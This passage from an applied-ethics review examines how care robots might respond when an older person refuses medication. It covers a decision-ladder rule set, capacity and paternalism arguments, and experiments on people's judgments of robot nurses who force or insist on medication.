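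Even wide and lasting agreement can be mistaken. The American Medical Association adopted its code of ethics in 1847 but, according to Berlinger, did not require doctors to be honest with patients until the 1980s. A care robot that followed the code as it stood in 1950 could have hidden a diagnosis from a patient without breaking any duty of honesty in the code.

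## May a robot override a refusal?

In most of the studies above, people wanted a refusal to stand unless someone could be seriously harmed. Whether a robot may override a refusal when harm is likely depends on what "override" means. After a resident refuses a tablet, a robot could remind her again, try to persuade her, tell a care worker, call emergency services or, if it were strong enough, force her to swallow it.

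Only force takes the decision away from her completely, but the other four acts can still pressure her. A second reminder is a small annoyance, while a tenth may make her give in to get some peace. Persuasion respects her if the robot gives true reasons and then stops, but not if it exaggerates the danger. As one relative told Zhong and Schmiedel, a robot "should motivate but not decide". A report takes away her control over who knows about her health, and the care worker who receives it may press her harder than the robot did. An emergency call brings strangers into her home, though she can send the paramedics away if she is able to decide for herself.

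People may also disagree about which act is worst. A resident who fears her family will move her into a care home might rather get ten reminders than have the robot call her son once.

A refusal may not stay private even if the robot only records it. In the Dublin group's simulation, described in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), a care worker reviews the robot's records several times a week, so recording a missed dose amounts to reporting it a few days late. That delay is far too long for insulin, though it hardly matters for a vitamin.

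### What a competent refusal means

In medical ethics, a competent adult may refuse treatment even if the refusal will probably be fatal. There are a few exceptions, such as some laws on compulsory psychiatric treatment. As Soares, Piçarra and colleagues explain in *Ethics 4.0* (2023), the international code for nurses requires them to give patients the information they need and to respect a refusal. Under the code, nurses should also consider whether a cognitive or emotional impairment has compromised the patient's ability to decide.

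A person has decision-making capacity if she can understand the relevant information, see that it applies to her, weigh it and communicate a choice. Capacity concerns one decision at one time, so a resident may be unable to manage her savings but able to refuse a tablet, or confused at night but clear in the morning. Her choice doesn't have to be wise. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody may treat a person as incapable merely because her decision is unwise.

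If a resident has capacity, the danger of missing a dose is a reason to make sure she understands the risk, but not to overrule her. If she lacks capacity, other people have to decide in her interests, and how much they may do to get her to take the dose depends partly on the danger. For example, a carer can let a confused man spit out a vitamin, but should do much more to get him to take insulin.

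Buchanan and Brock, whose cases the Andersons used, would require a higher standard of capacity for a more dangerous decision. Critics object that a patient could then be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, although both answers depend on understanding the same facts. A designer could still have a robot check a resident's understanding more carefully when the resident refuses insulin than when they refuse a painkiller. But none of the robots described so far can assess capacity, and wrongly judging a resident capable or incapable could have serious consequences.

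Liedo, who argues against paternalistic robots, thinks a home robot should presume that its user has capacity. Paternalism means interfering with someone's liberty for that person's own good. If a user ought to avoid salt, a relative might be justified in trying to keep it out of her meals, but Liedo doubts that a robot would be. Liedo draws partly on Ho, who argues in *Moral difference between humans and robots* that some paternalistic acts are permissible for people but not for robots. As Liedo explains the argument, such acts require the right kind of relationship, which a robot can't have. For example, a parent may forbid a child to eat more candy, but a stranger probably may not.

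This is a good argument against a robot that overrides people on its own judgment, but it is weaker when the robot carries out somebody else's decision. If Ruth's doctor has told the robot to phone the surgery after two missed doses, the relationship that matters is Ruth's with her doctor. Liedo's position is compatible with this, since it allows a robot to take part in paternalistic actions for which people are responsible.

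### The decision ladder

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, apply the York group's method to a refusal of medicine. They use a decision ladder, a diagram of how someone takes in a situation, makes a choice and carries it out. For a refusal, the steps are:

1. A timer goes off, and the robot tells the user that it is time for the medicine.
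2. The user refuses. The robot compares this with what should be happening and checks whether the medicine is critical, meaning that the user's health could suffer significantly without it.
3. Someone predicts the consequences of each option and decides whether preventing harm or respecting autonomy comes first.
4. That goal determines the result the robot should aim for. If the medicine is critical, the user should take it as soon as possible. If not, the robot should stand down and raise the subject later.
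5. The robot works out the necessary tasks and performs them.

People do the third step before the robot goes into use. Townsend and colleagues think a robot can respond to cues and follow stored rules but can't yet reason about the wider context.

They then add defeaters for critical medicines that can wait and for repeated refusals, which produces four rules:

| Medicine | Example | What the robot does after a refusal |
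|---|---|---|
| Critical and urgent | Insulin, asthma inhaler | Gives the medicine and calls support immediately |
| Critical but less urgent | Antibiotic | Waits two hours, then gives the medicine and calls support |
| Not critical | Vitamin | Does not give the medicine, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical, tenth refusal in a row | Vitamin | Calls support and resets the count |

The rules for critical medicines are hard to accept as written, because the paper does not explain how a robot would give insulin to a user who refuses it. If the robot used force, it would do something a nurse may not do to a competent patient. If it only offered the insulin again, she might refuse again, and the outcome would depend on the call for support. The ladder also has no step for checking capacity, although Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that real situations may require an assessment of the user's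 emotional or cognitive state. A better rule might have the robot explain the danger and call support, unless the user has already settled the matter with her doctor.

The coded rules also differ from the English ones in three ways. In English, the robot must wait two hours before giving an antibiotic, but the code requires it to give the antibiotic within two hours, so it could do so at once. For a critical medicine of medium urgency, the English rules set the two-hour wait, but the code sets a one-minute deadline. For non-critical medicines, the code requires the robot to count the refusal but doesn't forbid it to give the medicine. A check for contradictions would miss all three differences, because the coded rules are consistent with one another.

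Townsend and colleagues do not claim that these choices are right. They advise stakeholders to choose from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, as if they did not know which person in the situation they would be, and expect this to favour whoever is worst off. When someone refuses insulin, it isn't obvious whether the worst off is the person who dies without it or the person who has to live with a robot that ignores her refusals.

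No stakeholders have taken part yet, so the two hours and the ten refusals are only illustrations. Townsend and colleagues plan to interview experts. They include patients among the people to consult in one place, but list only doctors, nurses and carers in another.

### One refusal, six approaches

Suppose a resident who understands the risks refuses her blood-pressure tablet one morning. She has not missed a dose before and gives no reason. In the table, "reported" marks what a design's authors have described, and "inferred" marks what we infer by applying the design to this case.

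| Approach | What the robot needs to know | What it would do | Who answers for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle learned from ethicists | How much harm or benefit depends on the dose (reported) | Accept the refusal if little depends on it, otherwise notify the overseer (reported) | The ethicist, and the doctor who enters the figures (inferred) |
| The user's own values | How she ranks health, autonomy and privacy (reported) | Drop the subject for someone like Walter, or explain the risk again to someone like Ruth (inferred) | The user (inferred) |
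| Written rules, using the ladder | Whether the tablet is critical and urgent, and how often she has refused (reported) | Count the refusal if the tablet is not critical. If it is critical but can wait, give it and call support after two hours (inferred from the reported rules) | The stakeholders who wrote the rules (reported) |
| A character that can bend rules | The tablet's importance, missed doses, expert verdicts and character settings (reported) | Probably report at once or after two follow-ups, as it did when a simulated resident broke a promise to take the tablet (inferred) | The practitioner, and whoever chose the character (inferred) |
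| A language model | The conversation, the drug and any wishes in its prompt (inferred) | Unknown without a test of this case | The developer and whoever wrote the prompt (inferred) |
| Leaving the choice to people | That she has refused, and whom to tell (inferred) | Pass the refusal to a nurse, as agreed beforehand (inferred) | The nurse (inferred) |

Several of these robots would eventually tell a person about a refusal, but how soon varies a great deal. Under the ladder's rules, a resident could refuse a daily tablet for ten days before anyone heard about it, if somebody had classified the tablet as non-critical.

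That classification is difficult for blood-pressure tablets. One missed dose usually does little harm, but months without treatment raise the risk of a stroke. Suddenly stopping a few of these drugs, such as clonidine, can cause a dangerous rise in blood pressure. A doctor or pharmacist should therefore tell the robot which tablet she has refused and for how long.

When a competent resident refuses her medicine, it seems best for the robot to ask why, make sure she knows the risk, and then do what she agreed to beforehand. If she made no such agreement, one missed tablet seems a weak reason to tell anyone against her will. Sudden confusion would be a much stronger reason to call someone, whichever medicine she had refused.

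### Forced medication by a robot nurse

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues studied how people judge forced medication, an extreme way to override a refusal. An anthropologist first interviewed 30 residents aged 69 to 97 from nine care homes in southern Finland. Each resident heard a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates an unwilling patient.

The most common reactions were aversion and fear, mainly because the patient had lost their autonomy. Many residents focused so much on this that they forgot the nurse was a robot. Those who needed the most care reacted slightly less strongly, and a few supposed they would get used to anything. This may be an example of the adaptive preferences that worry Misselhorn.

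When the interviewer asked the residents to imagine a human nurse instead, some thought this would be worse, because a human would know what they were doing. Many others thought they could at least ask a human for reasons or empathy. One woman of 73 pointed out that a human nurse could ask the doctor what the order meant. Two thirds of the residents held the doctor or the programmer responsible for the robot's act. Many were unsure who was ultimately responsible but insisted that it wasn't the robot.

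Laakasuo and colleagues then ran four experiments. They report 2,150 participants in total, although their figures for the separate experiments add up to 2,103 recruited and 1,883 analysed. Participants read a story set in 2035 about either a nurse called Lena or a robot nurse with a similar name. A patient in compulsory hospital treatment refuses a medicine that the chief physician has called imperative. The nurse's experience, or the robot's database, indicates that the patient could do without it. The nurse or robot then either forces the patient to take the medicine or disobeys the physician's order. Participants rated their agreement with ten statements about the action, such as that it was morally right, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

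In all four experiments, nurses who respected the refusal got better ratings on average than nurses who used force. Human and robot nurses generally got about the same ratings when they respected it, but the robot got worse ratings than the human when it used force.

| Participants | What the experiment varied | How far the robot rated below the human for using force | Size of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
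| 135 library visitors | Only the nurse and the decision | 0.97 points | 0.03 |
| 981 people online | Whether the nurse was competent | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if not | 0.02 |
| 267 library visitors | Whether the patient was alive the next day | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead | 0.03 |
| 500 people online | Whether the doctor was human or an AI | About 0.7 | 0.06 |

The last column gives partial eta squared for the extra penalty on robots that use force. This is the share of the variation in ratings that the penalty explains, excluding variation explained by the other factors. These effects are small, and the choice between force and respect had a larger effect in every experiment, from 0.03 to 0.17. Laakasuo and colleagues report a gap of 1.44 points for the last experiment, but their test statistics fit a gap about half that size, so the reported figure is probably the sum of two comparisons.

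The gap remained when the story described the robot as precise and well regarded, so it did not arise merely because people assume that robots are incompetent. It also remained whether the patient lived or died, and whether a human or an AI doctor gave the order. People approved more of disobeying the AI doctor than the human one, especially when the nurse was also a robot.

Participants did not always favour respecting the patient's refusal, however. They rated an incompetent human nurse 0.35 points higher for obeying the doctor than for respecting the refusal. In an additional experiment with 403 people, recruited through Finnish student unions, respecting the refusal did not significantly change the average rating. In the stories, respecting the refusal always meant disobeying a doctor. Laakasuo and colleagues recognise that participants may have valued the patient's autonomy, or may have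 liked robots that can question an order.

### A nurse who insists without using force

Soares and colleagues tested a milder way of overriding a refusal. Their 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, read about a human or robot nurse, again called Lena, who looks after a woman at home. The patient has a physical illness but no cognitive problems, and refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. The story ends with Lena either respecting the decision or telling the patient that she will have to take the medicine.

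| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Respects the refusal | Does not accept the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Warmth differed by far the most, with a partial eta squared of 0.25. The figures for competence and trustworthiness were below 0.02, so designers should give those differences little weight. The difference in trustworthiness also appeared only when Lena had explained the benefits of the medicine. Perhaps a nurse who recommends a medicine and then immediately gives way seems less sincere.

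Participants held the human nurse more responsible than the robot (4.44 against 3.30), which fits the views of the care-home residents in Finland. But the nurse and the robot did not differ significantly in moral acceptability. Both scored about 4.5 when they refused to accept the patient's decision, so there was no sign of the gap that Laakasuo and colleagues found.

The most likely reason is that Lena used no force. People may tolerate a robot that insists but be frightened of one that forces a patient to swallow something. Lena also gave a reason in every version of the story, whereas the Finnish residents had missed being able to ask the robot for reasons. The human and robot nurses may also have seemed more alike because both followed instructions from an AI system. Neither study varied these features separately. An experiment could do so by having a human and a robot either insist or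 use force, with and without an explanation.

### What the stories can and can't show

Stories let researchers change one fact at a time and study acts that nobody could ethically stage, such as forced medication. But hardly anyone in the experiments was in the patient's position. The average age ranged from 29 to 42 across the four main experiments by Laakasuo and colleagues. In the experiment by Soares and colleagues, it was 39, and only 11.5 per cent of participants had ever needed care themselves. The 30 Finnish residents were in care, but they heard only the story in which a robot uses force, because the researchers thought long questionnaires would be too taxing for them.

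The stories also leave out the facts that matter most for the medication dilemma. None of the experiments compared a dangerous refusal with a harmless one, or a competent patient with a confused one. The Finnish story involves compulsory treatment but doesn't specify whether the patient is competent to decide. Its results therefore can't show whether people would want a robot to do more when a patient refuses insulin than when a patient refuses a painkiller.

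Even a representative survey of older people would not settle what a robot may do. In the experiment on outcomes, people judged the same decision more harshly if the patient died the next day of a sudden illness. The story did not connect the death with the nurse's decision, though some participants may have suspected a connection. If approval depends on events the nurse could not have foreseen, it is a poor guide to whether the decision was right. A majority also can't waive a patient's right to refuse. Approval is more useful for predicting which robots people will accept and for showing designers where they need to explain a decision.

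### Evidence from older people and real devices

Newer studies include more older people and actual devices, though they don't test a refusal directly. For *Promising directions for human-robot interactions defined by older adults* (2024), Ostrowski, Zhang and colleagues worked for a year with 28 people aged 70 to 94, who had a small social robot called Jibo at home for at least a month. Participants readily accepted medication reminders and wanted the robot to be able to alert emergency services and family. They were more reluctant to have it track or monitor them, and they still worried about autonomy and privacy after living with Jibo.

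These participants were therefore comfortable with a mild response to a missed tablet and a strong response to an emergency. They had more doubts about the monitoring a robot would need to report missed doses.

*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) compares three versions of a system that recognises medicines, reminds people to take them and logs each dose. One version asked for confirmation, one logged automatically but let users undo an entry, and one was fully automatic. The 53 participants found the fully automatic version less disruptive but rated it lower for autonomy, trust and dignity. The paper also reports interviews with 11 older adults, whose preferences differed clearly, partly because of privacy concerns and how vulnerable they felt. A robot that reports refusals could similarly tell the resident what it is about to send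 and let her correct it.

People whose memory is failing may want more help. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), most of the older adults with memory impairment wanted an AI agent to take an active part in decisions about their health. One imagined the family first talking among themselves, then meeting again with the agent to give it a single set of instructions. Such a meeting, held while the person can still take part, would be a good time to decide what a robot should do if they refuse a tablet. But several caregivers wanted the final say because they felt responsible, so the person's wishes could easily be overlooked.

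Researchers also know little about how people handle refusals when no robot is involved. *Medication refusal in residential aged care homes* (2026) notes that staff, not residents, usually control medicines in these homes, and that there is very little qualitative evidence on refusals. Researchers could next ask residents to choose in advance how a robot should respond when they refuse a harmless supplement, then record which settings the residents change over a month of use.
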